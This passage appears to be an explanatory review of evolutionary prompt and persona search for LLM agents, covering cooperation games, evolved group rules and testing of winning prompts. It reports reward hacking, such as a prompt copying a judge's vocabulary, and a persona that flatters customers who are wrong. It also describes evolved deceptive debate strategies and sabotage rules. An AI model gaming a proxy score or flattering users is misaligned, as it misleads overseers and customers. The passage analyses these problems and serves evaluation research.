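| One deceptive, three benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 10.75 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

Messages helped the deceptive newcomer and hurt the neutral one. A search that scored each agent by its own payoff would select the deceptive persona. So would one that scored the whole group, because the well-meaning groups cleaned too much and left apples unharvested, which the deceptive newcomer then picked. Only a search that scored groups by their lowest individual payoff would select the neutral newcomer, by a narrow margin of 1.50 to 1.38. The designer therefore has to decide whose payoff counts before the search can rank the personas.

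### Personality descriptions as genes

The first searches of this kind treated a personality description as a gene. In *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) gave each of 30 agents a sentence of about ten words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." Llama 2 13B, a small 2023 model, turned each sentence into a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by choosing a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Every agent played every other agent, and those with higher average payoffs had more offspring. In 5% of births, the model reworded the sentence to sound slightly more cooperative or more selfish, with the direction chosen at random.

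In the journal version, published under the same title, Suzuki and Arita (2024) report 15 trials of 1,000 generations. Populations switched between selfishness and cooperation without settling. In one trial, cooperation stayed near 5% for about 300 generations, reached about 75% around generation 850 and fell to 15% within another 50 generations. A typical selfish gene was "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely", and a typical cooperative one was "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." Some successful genes sounded kinder than the behavior they produced. For example, agents whose descriptions included "caring" or "genuinely" were among the best at defecting against a cooperator.

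Cooperation averaged 31%, compared with 50% in a control experiment where mutation flipped moves in the strategy directly. This difference doesn't show that personalities make agents selfish, because random flips push any strategy towards half cooperation and half defection, whereas the strategies produced from sentences depended on how Llama interpreted them. The researchers also stored the first strategy Llama produced for each sentence and reused it, even if the sentence could have produced others.

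*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) added conversation. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test on which cheating gained an average of 30 points, then discussed the results. An agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Each agent had scores out of seven for boldness and vengefulness. After each round of play, the two agents with the most points were each copied twice, the middle three were each copied once, and one trait of one agent changed to a random value.

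Over 40 rounds of selection, both traits circled the middle of the scale, and punishment rose and then settled. The researchers conclude that a balance of the two traits helps agents survive. That may be true, but random replacement would also pull the averages towards the middle, and with only seven agents chance has a large effect. When they evolved free descriptions of personality instead, one of five trials ended with many cheats, while in two others they soon disappeared. The discussions showed that in groups where nearly everyone cheated, agents punished whoever had punished a cheat.

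Newer models still respond strongly to personality prompts, but the effect depends on the opponent. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI models played against five fixed strategies. When the prompt set agreeableness to 1 out of 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of them. When the prompt described the model's own measured personality, GPT-4o cooperated more with an opponent that always defected, and earned less. GPT-5 became almost fully cooperative with opponents that returned cooperation, but its behavior towards the constant defector hardly changed. In self-reports, all the models also scored higher on agreeableness than people do, at about 4.3 against 3.7, so a blank persona is not a neutral starting point for a search.

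### Evolving rules for six agents on a grid

A search can evolve one set of rules for a whole group of agents instead of a separate persona for each. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) call such a set a constitution in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Each rule has a name, an instruction and a priority, and agents follow the highest-priority rule that applies.

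Six agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lived on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. One team of three needed 150 units of wood to build a shelter. The other needed 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Agents saw only the squares next to them. On each turn, an agent could take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated whoever had deposited least, so four of the six agents always died.

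The score was

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1.

The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. It ran for 30 iterations on three islands of ten rule sets each, and used a MAP-Elites grid to keep the rule sets varied. The same model rewrote the rules based on their score, productivity and conflict rate, and each new set got two test runs. The best score passed 0.25 at iteration 11 and 0.5 at iteration 18, and reached 0.577 at iteration 23 with a rule called "Deposit First". This rule required agents to immediately deposit anything they carried that their team needed.

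The final set has seven rules. The main ones cover depositing, staying ahead of the lowest depositor, gathering what the team lacks most, and broadcasting only when an agent finds two or more needed units. The last rule forbids attacks and theft except in response to an attack.

### Where the gain came from

The comparison included rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt and three human-written rules to be helpful, harmless and honest. Kumar and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs for each set of rules.

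| Rules | Productivity part | Survival part | Conflict part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.556 |
| Written by Claude | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.131 | 0 | −0.200 | 0 |

The survival part is the same for the first three sets, because two of six agents survive unless the agents kill each other: 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.1. A peaceful group therefore scores 0.1 plus half its productivity, and can't exceed 0.6. All of the evolved rules' lead of 0.307 over the human-written ones comes from productivity. So does about nine-tenths of their lead over Claude's, and most of the rest comes from less conflict. (The parts for Claude's rules add up to 0.336, slightly more than the published total.)

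The ten runs for the evolved rules include the two search runs on which those rules ranked first, which makes the average slightly too high. If those two runs averaged 0.577, the other eight averaged about 0.551, so the correction is tiny compared with the lead. But the published maximum for the ten runs is 0.570, so two of them cannot have averaged 0.577.

The productivity figures are harder to explain. Six agents that lose one member every ten turns have 180 turns in total. The published rules let an agent gather one unit per turn, and the projects need 300 units, so the reported 91% completion is impossible under those rules. Either agents could gather more than the description allows, or the software measured completion differently. The ranking may well still hold, since every set of rules presumably ran in the same software.

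Messages explain much of the difference in productivity. Agents with the human-written rules spent 62% of their actions on social acts (messages and gifts of resources). Agents with Claude's rules spent 55%, and agents with the evolved rules spent 0.9%. In one example, an agent with the human-written rules was carrying wood and announced "Found wood at (2,1), heading to deposit" instead of depositing it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents that all follow the same definite rules can predict each other without talking. A simpler explanation is that each message used up a turn.

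The comparison with Claude is also less fair than it looks. The paper describes Claude as knowing the objective, but the printed prompt explains the game without giving the scoring formula and says there is no explicit winner. Claude had one attempt and no feedback, while the search had 30 iterations with the score as feedback. A fair test would give Claude the formula and the same number of attempts.

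### Rules evolved against rival rules

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, split the six agents into two factions, Blue and Red, and gave each its own rules and projects. They removed the Overseer and tried three fitness targets:

- a faction's own score
- its own score minus its opponent's
- for Red only, 1 minus Blue's score.

With the first target, Red's rules evolved while Blue kept the winning rules from the earlier study. Red started with rules for sabotage, but it had nothing to gain from harming Blue and turned to building its own projects. Its score rose from 0.48 to a peak of 0.60, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.09.

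With the second target, the two sides did compete. Red still never overtook Blue's fixed rules in 30 generations, and trailed by 0.27 on average. When both sides evolved, they were nearly level on average, but Blue scored only 0.19 in the last generation. Changing the game protected Blue more than any change to Blue's rules did. When the researchers made attacks nearly useless unless an ally stood next to the target, Red's average deficit grew to 0.66.

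The third target rewarded Red only for damage. With two test runs per rule set, Red soon pushed Blue's score down to 0.13, but by generation 30 the score was back up to 0.49 and Red's rules had become productive again. The model that wrote the mutations seems to have been biased toward constructive rules, and with noisy scores selection was too weak to remove them. With five test runs, Red kept Blue's score below 0.40 throughout. Each setting was searched only once, so the number of test runs may not fully explain the difference. Neither search matched a hand-written 20-line program, which killed every Blue agent by turn 8.

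The same researchers also used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that grows and is then shared equally. Blue began with cooperative rules and Red with free-riding ones, and each faction evolved to raise its own score. Both finished near 0.78, close to the maximum of 0.8, with four different growth rates for the pool. The researchers describe this as an equilibrium between cooperators and free-riders. But their score rises with use of the pool and falls when members of the same faction free-ride, so Red's free-riders were under pressure from the first generation to stop free-riding.

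### Rules the agents vote on

Agents can also write their own rules while they play. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved rules with deliberation, in which each agent could propose two amendments every ten turns and the amendments were decided by majority vote. A third set of groups had no rules. Each score below is the average of ten runs. The scoring formula is the same as in the first grid study, but productivity and conflict are defined separately for each game.

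| Game | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules won clearly in the first two games, but the differences in trading could easily be chance. The seven rules in the grid result have the same names as the earlier winners and nearly the same wording, so they are probably the same set rather than a second discovery of the same norms.

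In the public goods game, each player received ten tokens a round, and the pool grew by half before the players shared it. Each contributed token returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the player who gave it. Under the evolved rules, agents were to contribute all ten tokens, spend one token punishing anyone who gave less, and announce that they would contribute. Deliberating agents preferred minimum contributions and automatic penalties, which the software did not enforce.

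Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap to punishment, which they say no deliberating group proposed. But they checked this by searching the adopted rules for keywords, which would miss proposals that were voted down. Only ten of the 30 groups were playing a game with a punishment action. The published results also show no spending on punishment in any public goods run. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make agents contribute, or they may have just obeyed the rule to contribute. Running the evolved rules without the punishment clause would show which explanation is right.

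Free-riding alone can't explain the low scores of groups without rules. These groups averaged 0.336, below the 0.35 that a group would have scored if nobody had contributed anything. They were losing wealth in some other way, but the published figures don't show how.

The evolved rules failed when the researchers cut the pool multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75. At that multiplier, players who all contributed everything ended each round with 7.5 tokens, instead of the 10 they would have kept by contributing nothing. The evolved rules still required full contribution and came last, scoring 0.477, against 0.513 with no rules and 0.536 with deliberation. Their score had barely changed, but only because the formula measures wealth relative to what full contribution would earn, so a group that always contributes everything scores 0.475 at any multiplier, even when it loses tokens by doing so. The deliberating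 agents knew the new multiplier, so a fair comparison would use rules evolved for it.

### Whether the norms were discovered

In the first grid study, the search found useful rules that were in neither Claude's rules nor the human-written set, such as depositing before doing anything else. Kumar and colleagues conclude from the study that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed", but people had prescribed much of what made those rules good.

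The ban on attacks is the clearest case. The score subtracts points for conflict, and the model that rewrote the rules received the conflict rate each time. The evolved rule includes the reason: "Minimizing conflict protects score." Even without the penalty, agents would probably have had some reason to avoid fighting, since the sabotage rules also lowered productivity and left no survivors. Finding out how much the penalty mattered would require repeating the search without it. The published check only rescored finished rule sets with different weights. The ranking it tested couldn't change, because the evolved rules did at least as well as the human-written ones on every part of the score, and the human-written ones did better than the sabotage rules on every part.

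The instructions for rewriting the rules also included checking whether the rules were "specific enough" and whether agents were "wasting turns". The search then produced specific rules and agents that sent few messages, and the researchers present both among their main findings. In the public goods study, the instructions stated outright that the group does best when everyone contributes fully.

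The game's design also reflected value choices. The survival part of the score is meant to protect the worst-off agents, but no rule could save more than two of six. In the later grid study, which ran for 80 turns with an elimination every ten, no agent survived any run, yet the evolved rules still scored 0.458 for "stability". A designer who cared most about survival would have had to change the Overseer, which the search could not do.

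The rewriting model can also introduce biases, which a control without selection can detect. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in its study of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which answered arithmetic questions for pay and differed only in their system prompts. Mutated copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and the agents had no access to the payment rule. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In one that charged for every output token, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. This market didn't reward wrong answers, but prompts that saved tokens also cut out the working that the model needed.

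In the control, the software replaced agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That increase wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it was half as large as the increase in the accuracy market. Rewriting alone may make prompts more thorough. None of the constitution studies reports such a control, so some of their specific, orderly rules could be ones that gpt-oss-120b tends to write regardless of the score.

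The results also depend on which model plays the game. In the donor game of *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents gave away resources that doubled in value for the recipient, and the higher-scoring half of each generation passed on its strategies. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation grew among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shrank among those running GPT-4o. A company's models don't always rank the same, since *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models. In *CoopEval* (2026), every modern model tested defected throughout the unmodified dilemmas, and selection increased cooperation only after the researchers added mechanisms designed to make cooperation advantageous.

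## Testing whether the winning prompt is better

The shop's search ended with persona G, which passed nine complaints out of ten. On a hundred new complaints, G would probably pass fewer than ninety, because the search kept the highest scorer of eight personas, and a persona can come first through quality, luck or both. The more candidates a search tries, the more luck is likely to have raised the winner's score.

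### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a search tries 50 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. It scores each one on 100 questions, with independent errors. The standard error of a score, roughly its typical distance from 70%, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is

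70 + 2.25 × 4.6 ≈ 80.

The search appears to have gained ten points, and none of the gain is real. On 100 new questions the winner will average 70%.

In practice all 50 prompts answer the same 100 questions, so their errors aren't independent. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, which can't put one prompt ahead of another. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' scores, the expected best score becomes

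70 + 2.25 × 4.6 × √(1 − ρ).

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 combinations of prompts on the same 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. Question difficulty explained between 19% and 91% of the variation in scores. Using those shares as ρ gives an expected best score that falls from 79% to 73% as the share rises. Testing every prompt on the same questions therefore makes the winner's lead more trustworthy. The winner's absolute score can still be several points too high or too low, because the questions as a whole may be easy or hard.

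Real prompts also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. If true accuracies have standard deviation s and the independent errors have standard deviation e, the real share of the lead is on average s² / (s² + e²). When s and e are equal, half the lead remains on new questions, on average.

The gap can be very large when the search uses few questions. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) used a deliberately simple optimiser. A model writes each prompt after seeing a few random examples, and the software scores the prompts on a validation set and keeps the one with the highest score.

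| Test | Model | Winner's validation score (%) | Winner's test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.0 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 66.7 | 55.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 96.7 | 51.5 |
| IFBench | Qwen3 8B | 88.3 | 43.9 |

For AIME, the search scored 20 prompts on 15 problems each. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 48% and errors were independent, the best score would average about 72%, so luck could explain most of the gap for GPT-4.1 Mini. Luck can't explain the IFBench gaps, where the same calculation gives about 69% for GPT-4.1 Mini, far below 96.7%. The IFBench validation items were probably easier than the test items or of a different kind.

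More validation questions helped. When Chen used all 45 available AIME problems with Qwen3 8B, the winning prompt scored 55.6% in validation and 53.3% on the test. With only the first 15 problems in the file, the winner scored 73.3% and 46.0%. More searching without more questions can lower test accuracy, as happened on LiveBench-Math when the budget rose from 620 rollouts to 1,860, even though validation accuracy increased.

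### Three separate sets of tasks

The shop needs three sets of complaints. The model that rewrites the personas can read failures from the first set, the search ranks candidates on the second, and the shop uses the third once, after the search has finished. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that splits 100 to 300 examples equally between finding failures and choosing a prompt, and keeps a separate test set. TIPER similarly divides its tasks into search, rank and test sets.

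Separating the first set from the second guards against prompts that contain memorised details. A rule about one customer's missing lamp would raise the score on the complaint that inspired it but not on others. Separating the second from the third removes the part of the winning score that came from luck, but only if nobody uses the third set to choose a prompt. In one comparison, Chen followed an earlier optimiser's practice of reporting the best test score among the five top-ranked prompts, and acknowledges that this makes the scores too optimistic.

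The test tasks should also differ from the search tasks as much as the prompt's future tasks will. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes a variant of GEPA that chooses feedback adaptively. With half of GEPA's budget, the variant's prompts beat GEPA's by 7.7 points on new conversations about services that had appeared in the search, and by 5.2 points on conversations about services that hadn't. A shop that plans to start selling furniture would learn more by holding back all the complaints about one product line than by holding back random complaints.

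### Comparing the winner with the prompt it would replace

Both prompts should face the same test tasks, and the shop should calculate an interval for the difference between them. Tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. If the prompts get different results on a share d of n tasks, and their pass rates differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − δ²) / n).

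Suppose two personas disagree on 20% of complaints and one is truly five percentage points better. The shop would need to test both on about 620 complaints to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to find out which part of an agent's instructions is worth optimising. They divided the agent's "harness", the text placed around the model, into a persona, a strategy, rules for formatting actions, and control rules, such as when to stop. They used GEPA to evolve one part at a time while the others stayed empty. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. With an empty harness, it completed 64.2% of the 134 test tasks.

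| Part evolved | Change in tasks completed (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.0 | 0.22 |
| Strategy | +0.7 | 1.00 |
| Format rules | +0.7 | 1.00 |
| Control rules | +11.9 | 0.005 |

The evolved control rules included opening closed containers before taking things from them and not repeating failed actions. The agent's results with and without these rules differed on 28 tasks, and on 22 of those it succeeded only with the rules. The paired interval for the gain in success rate is 4 to 19 points. The separate intervals for the two success rates overlap, so someone who looked only at those could have missed the gain.

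The persona's three-point gain is noise. With 32 rollouts, the persona search found no persona worth keeping and ended with its empty starting point, so the test compared an empty harness with itself. In another part of the study, the empty harness completed 67.2% of the tasks, also three points more than before. Of the four searches at this budget, only the one over control rules ended with any text. With 60 rollouts per part, all four did. The control rules then gained 5.2 points, which wasn't significant, and the gains from the other three parts added up to about zero.

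The shop can run a similar check on G by testing it against a blank persona and against G's instructions without the words "You are a warm hotel host". If the assistant does equally well without those words, the improvement comes from the remaining instructions.

Running G several times on each complaint shows how reliably G performs, but testing whether the method reliably finds something as good requires running the whole search again. Nguyen and colleagues ran a third search over control rules, with 64 rollouts, and its winner gained 8.2 points, just short of statistical significance. The three gains were 11.9, 8.2 and 5.2 points, so control rules probably do help on these tasks. The searches used different settings, but together they suggest that the first gain was somewhat high. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a search with 64 rollouts found no control rules worth keeping.

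Testing the prompt on a second model shows whether the gain depends on the model used. In the coin-flip study, Zhang and colleagues tested six optimisers on the HelpSteer2 task. All six improved Claude Haiku 4.5's average score, but only one improved that of Amazon's Nova Lite. On another task, one optimiser helped Haiku and four helped Nova Lite. A prompt that fails to transfer may still be the best choice for a team that uses only the original model, but the team should test it again whenever it changes models. Persona Generators passed this kind of test with two other models.

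People should also grade a sample of replies from both prompts without knowing which prompt produced them. An automated judge that is wrong about 13% of replies at random, the error rate of LinkedIn's better grader, would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 7.4. But a judge whose mistakes favour the winning prompt can create a false difference. Checking the judge on ordinary replies may not reveal this bias, because the search may have found a style that the judge overrates but that is rare in ordinary replies.

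### What the same money would buy without evolution

An evolutionary search should also beat cheaper ways of getting a prompt. One is random search, in which a model writes many prompts independently and the best-scoring one is kept. Random search has no parents, mutation or feedback on failures, so if it ties with the evolutionary search, that suggests those features added little. Chen's optimiser is a version of random search. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, it and GEPA both averaged 61.1, compared with 50.2 for the starting prompts. Chen's optimiser used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task and cost $7.70, while GEPA used 3,936 and cost $11.34.

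The exact tie is partly due to a second run on HoVer, a fact-checking task. Chen's first run used 620 rollouts and scored 45.7, but the published average uses a longer run, with 7,068 rollouts and a score of 54.7. With the first run, the average would have been 59.6. Random search still got most of GEPA's gain, but GEPA was clearly ahead on HotpotQA, where a prompt has to guide several searches in a row, by 65.0 to 59.0.

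Zhang and colleagues gave each of their six optimisers about 100 candidate prompts, 20 questions for the search and 100 for the test. Over four tasks and three repeats with Claude Haiku, 49% of the 72 winning prompts scored below the plain prompt. On three of the tasks the average gain was slightly negative. Every method helped on the fourth, HelpSteer2, because it needed a structured format that Haiku could produce but didn't use by default. Zhang and colleagues recommend simple sampling and ranking because it didn't overfit. But evolution was worth the effort on HelpSteer2, the one task with much to gain, where EvoPrompt raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8 and Promptbreeder raised it to 74.6, while sampling and ranking reached only 69.3.

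They also suggest a small test before any search. Someone writes 10 to 20 prompts, runs them on 20 questions, and goes ahead with the search if the best prompt beats the plain one by more than two points. This test separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but the best of 20 prompts will often look better by luck. With pass-or-fail marking, one extra correct answer out of 20 would add five points, which is enough to meet the threshold.

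Another alternative that takes little compute is to keep rewriting a single prompt. In *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), a teacher model repeatedly revises one prompt using feedback from its rollouts, with no population or Pareto frontier. The method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was roughly level with GEPA, while GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, did better on some tasks. The finished prompts, unchanged, also improved other models, especially those from the same family.

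Chang and Chen suggest that good reasoning by the teacher can replace part of the search. This is plausible, since a teacher that correctly diagnoses a failure needs fewer attempts to fix it. However, SePO did noticeably worse without its archive of earlier prompts, even with a strong model rewriting the prompts, so a method that repeatedly revises a single prompt may still need a way to return to an earlier version after a bad revision.

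The alternative that takes the least compute is one careful rewrite by a strong model. *RLPE* (2026) tests this baseline by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 write prompts without seeing validation scores. Claude's single attempts came close to the evolved persona program on product tests but fell far short of the evolved rules on the grid, where Claude didn't have the scoring formula. If the shop asks for 20 rewrites and keeps the best, it is doing a random search and has to test the winner as it would the winner of any other search.

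Counting rollouts leaves out the cost of running the model that reads failures and writes prompts, and sometimes a judge. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that beat GEPA on every task tested with the same number of calls to the model being prompted. The agent also does a lot of reasoning of its own, which that number excludes, but a full run cost under $20. It chose its final prompt by considering the whole history of the search instead of taking the top score, which may reduce the role of luck.

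Long prompts keep costing money after the search ends. GEPA's prompt for HoVer had 2,309 tokens and Chen's had 460. Over a million uses, the difference comes to about 1.8 billion input tokens, though providers often charge less for repeated text.

Equal budgets can also be unfair if they are too small for one method to finish a step. When Nguyen and colleagues divided 64 rollouts among the four parts of the harness, each part got 16, about as many as it takes to accept a single change. The method accepted no changes to any part, so it finished with the empty harness it had started from. Its score of 65.7% doesn't show how well it would work with enough rollouts.

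### Debate strategies evolved for persuasion and for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared training and test accuracy for two kinds of fitness. Two debaters read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A judge model that hadn't read the story then chose an answer. Each debater followed a strategy prompt from one of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, sympathy, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. The families evolved separately for 20 generations, and the inept family kept its worst strategies as a control.

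In the persuasion version, a strategy gained fitness when it won debates, whether or not its answer was right. In the truth version, pairs of strategies gained fitness when the judge chose the right answer. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The figures below are training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive figure means accuracy was lower on new questions.

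| Model size | Fitness | 3 questions per set | 5 per set | 10 per set | 100 per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Persuasion | −2.3 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| 7B | Truth | 11.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 32B | Persuasion | 1.5 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 32B | Truth | 3.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| 72B | Persuasion | −7.1 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 72B | Truth | 2.6 | −6.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap between training and test accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and Reedi and colleagues conclude that it generalises better. But a small gap doesn't show that a prompt is good, since a search that learned nothing would also have a gap near zero. Selecting for truth inflates training accuracy because it favours strategies that got lucky on the training questions. Selecting for persuasion should inflate it less, because it doesn't reward training accuracy directly. Test accuracy is more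 useful evidence, and persuasion frequently matched or exceeded truth on it.

The largest gaps come from tests with only three questions. The published intervals reflect differences among the top 15 strategies from one search, so they don't cover how results might vary with different test questions or another search. With 100 questions, persuasion's figure was lower by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 for the 72B model, but higher by 1.6 for the 32B model. Besides fitness, the two versions differed in their mutation instructions, which were to produce persuasive prompts in one and truth-seeking prompts in the other.

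The study does include a good baseline for evolution itself. A model wrote as many strategies as the search had produced, but without building on the winners. Excluding the inept family, the evolved strategies had an average rating of 544 and the baseline strategies 412, which corresponds to the evolved strategies winning about 68% of debates against the baseline. Evolution therefore made the strategies more persuasive, though not always in a desirable way. In one run with the 7B model, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two generations.

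### Metaculus's search for forecasting prompts

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, ran an evolution-inspired search in 2025 for prompts that would make models better at predicting events. He started with 25 prompts, then repeatedly mutated and combined the top five until he had tested 100 prompts on 112 training questions. He then tested the best few on 230 test questions. A forecast of 50% on every question scores 0, and the best possible score on the test set was 38.8.

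| Model | Existing prompt, test score | First in training, test score | Second in training, test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. For two of the three models, the prompt that came second in training did better on the test than the first-place prompt, so small differences in training score among the top prompts were unreliable. Large differences were more reliable, since prompts that did very badly in training also did badly on the test.

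GPT-4.1 Nano gained 18 points with the second prompt, which is too much to dismiss even though that prompt was the better of two on the test. GPT-4.1's gain of 6.5 points is less certain. Because all the prompts answered the same questions, intervals for the paired differences would be more informative than these separate intervals. For DeepSeek-R1, the search found nothing better than the existing prompt. The prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1 Nano and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, but did worse than the existing prompt with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

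### A flaw in both sets

Testing on new tasks can show whether a prompt won by luck, but it won't expose a flaw in the scorer if the same scorer marks both sets. If the shop's judge passes any reply that apologises, an apologetic persona will do well on both old and new complaints. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites Yang's finding that optimising against a judge not grounded in real outcomes led to overfitting without improving validity on held-out tasks. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that evidence of an improvement should be independent of the score that produced it.

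The Metaculus search has a flaw of this kind, which Wilson points out. The score treats the average forecast of the site's users as the true probability, so that forecasts can be scored before the events happen. Suppose the users' average is 60% and the true probability is 90%. A model that forecasts 90% scores −42, while one that copies the users scores 3. Scored against the true probability, the first would average 53 and the second 20. A prompt that made a model better at guessing the users' average would win both in training and on the test. Once the questions resolve, Metaculus can score the same forecasts again to find out whether such a prompt also predicts events.

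## Why a higher score can mean worse behaviour

A flawed scorer doesn't always mislead a search. If the shop's judge marks every persona 15 points too high, the best persona still ranks first. A judge that is right on average can do more damage if it overrates flattery and underrates honest refusals, because the search will then favour flattering personas. The harm depends on which candidates the scorer gets wrong and whether the search can reach them.

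### Proxy score and intended reward

Wahi sets this out formally. A policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible reply to each task. With the weights fixed, every prompt produces a policy. Let R(x, y) be the intended reward, meaning how good reply y to task x really is. Let R̂(x, y) be the proxy score, the measurable quantity that the search optimises in its place. Averaged over tasks and replies, these give

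J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)],

and the gap between them is

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

The search sees only Ĵ. The shop can at best estimate J, for instance by asking experienced staff to review replies.

Suppose the shop replaces its judge with customers' thumbs-up ratings. These figures are invented:

| Persona | Thumbs-up, Ĵ | Handled correctly, J | Gap, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk technician | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
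| Warm host who checks the order record | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Warm host who takes the customer's word | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

Replacing the technician with the first host improves both the ratings and the service. Replacing the first host with the second raises the ratings but makes the service worse, because the second host tells customers who are wrong about their orders that they are right, and they like hearing it.

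That last step is over-optimisation. If πₜ is the policy at step t of the search, over-optimisation occurs when

Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) and J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

A large gap between R̂ and R isn't enough to show that a higher score can mean worse behaviour. If R̂ = R + c for some constant c, the gap is c for every persona, and the scorer still ranks them all correctly.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy score by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the intended task. It can happen without over-optimisation. If a search adds a phrase that the judge scores highly and the replies are otherwise the same, Ĵ rises and J stays the same. Wahi cites a production case of this kind, in which a prompt copied the judge's vocabulary.

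In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One of their examples is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

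"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when every possible mixture of behaviours is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Other unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, such as those produced by prompts up to a fixed length. But this doesn't guarantee that customer ratings are unhackable, and the ratings in the table are hackable.

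*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too restrictive. It says a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level that the true reward must fall below. If the shop set that level at the technician's 0.70, the second host wouldn't count as reward hacking, even though it is worse than the first. Over-optimisation is easier to establish because it only requires comparing two candidates on both measures.

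### How warmth can turn into agreement

Separate studies support the steps in the shop's example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. Ratings can therefore reward agreement.

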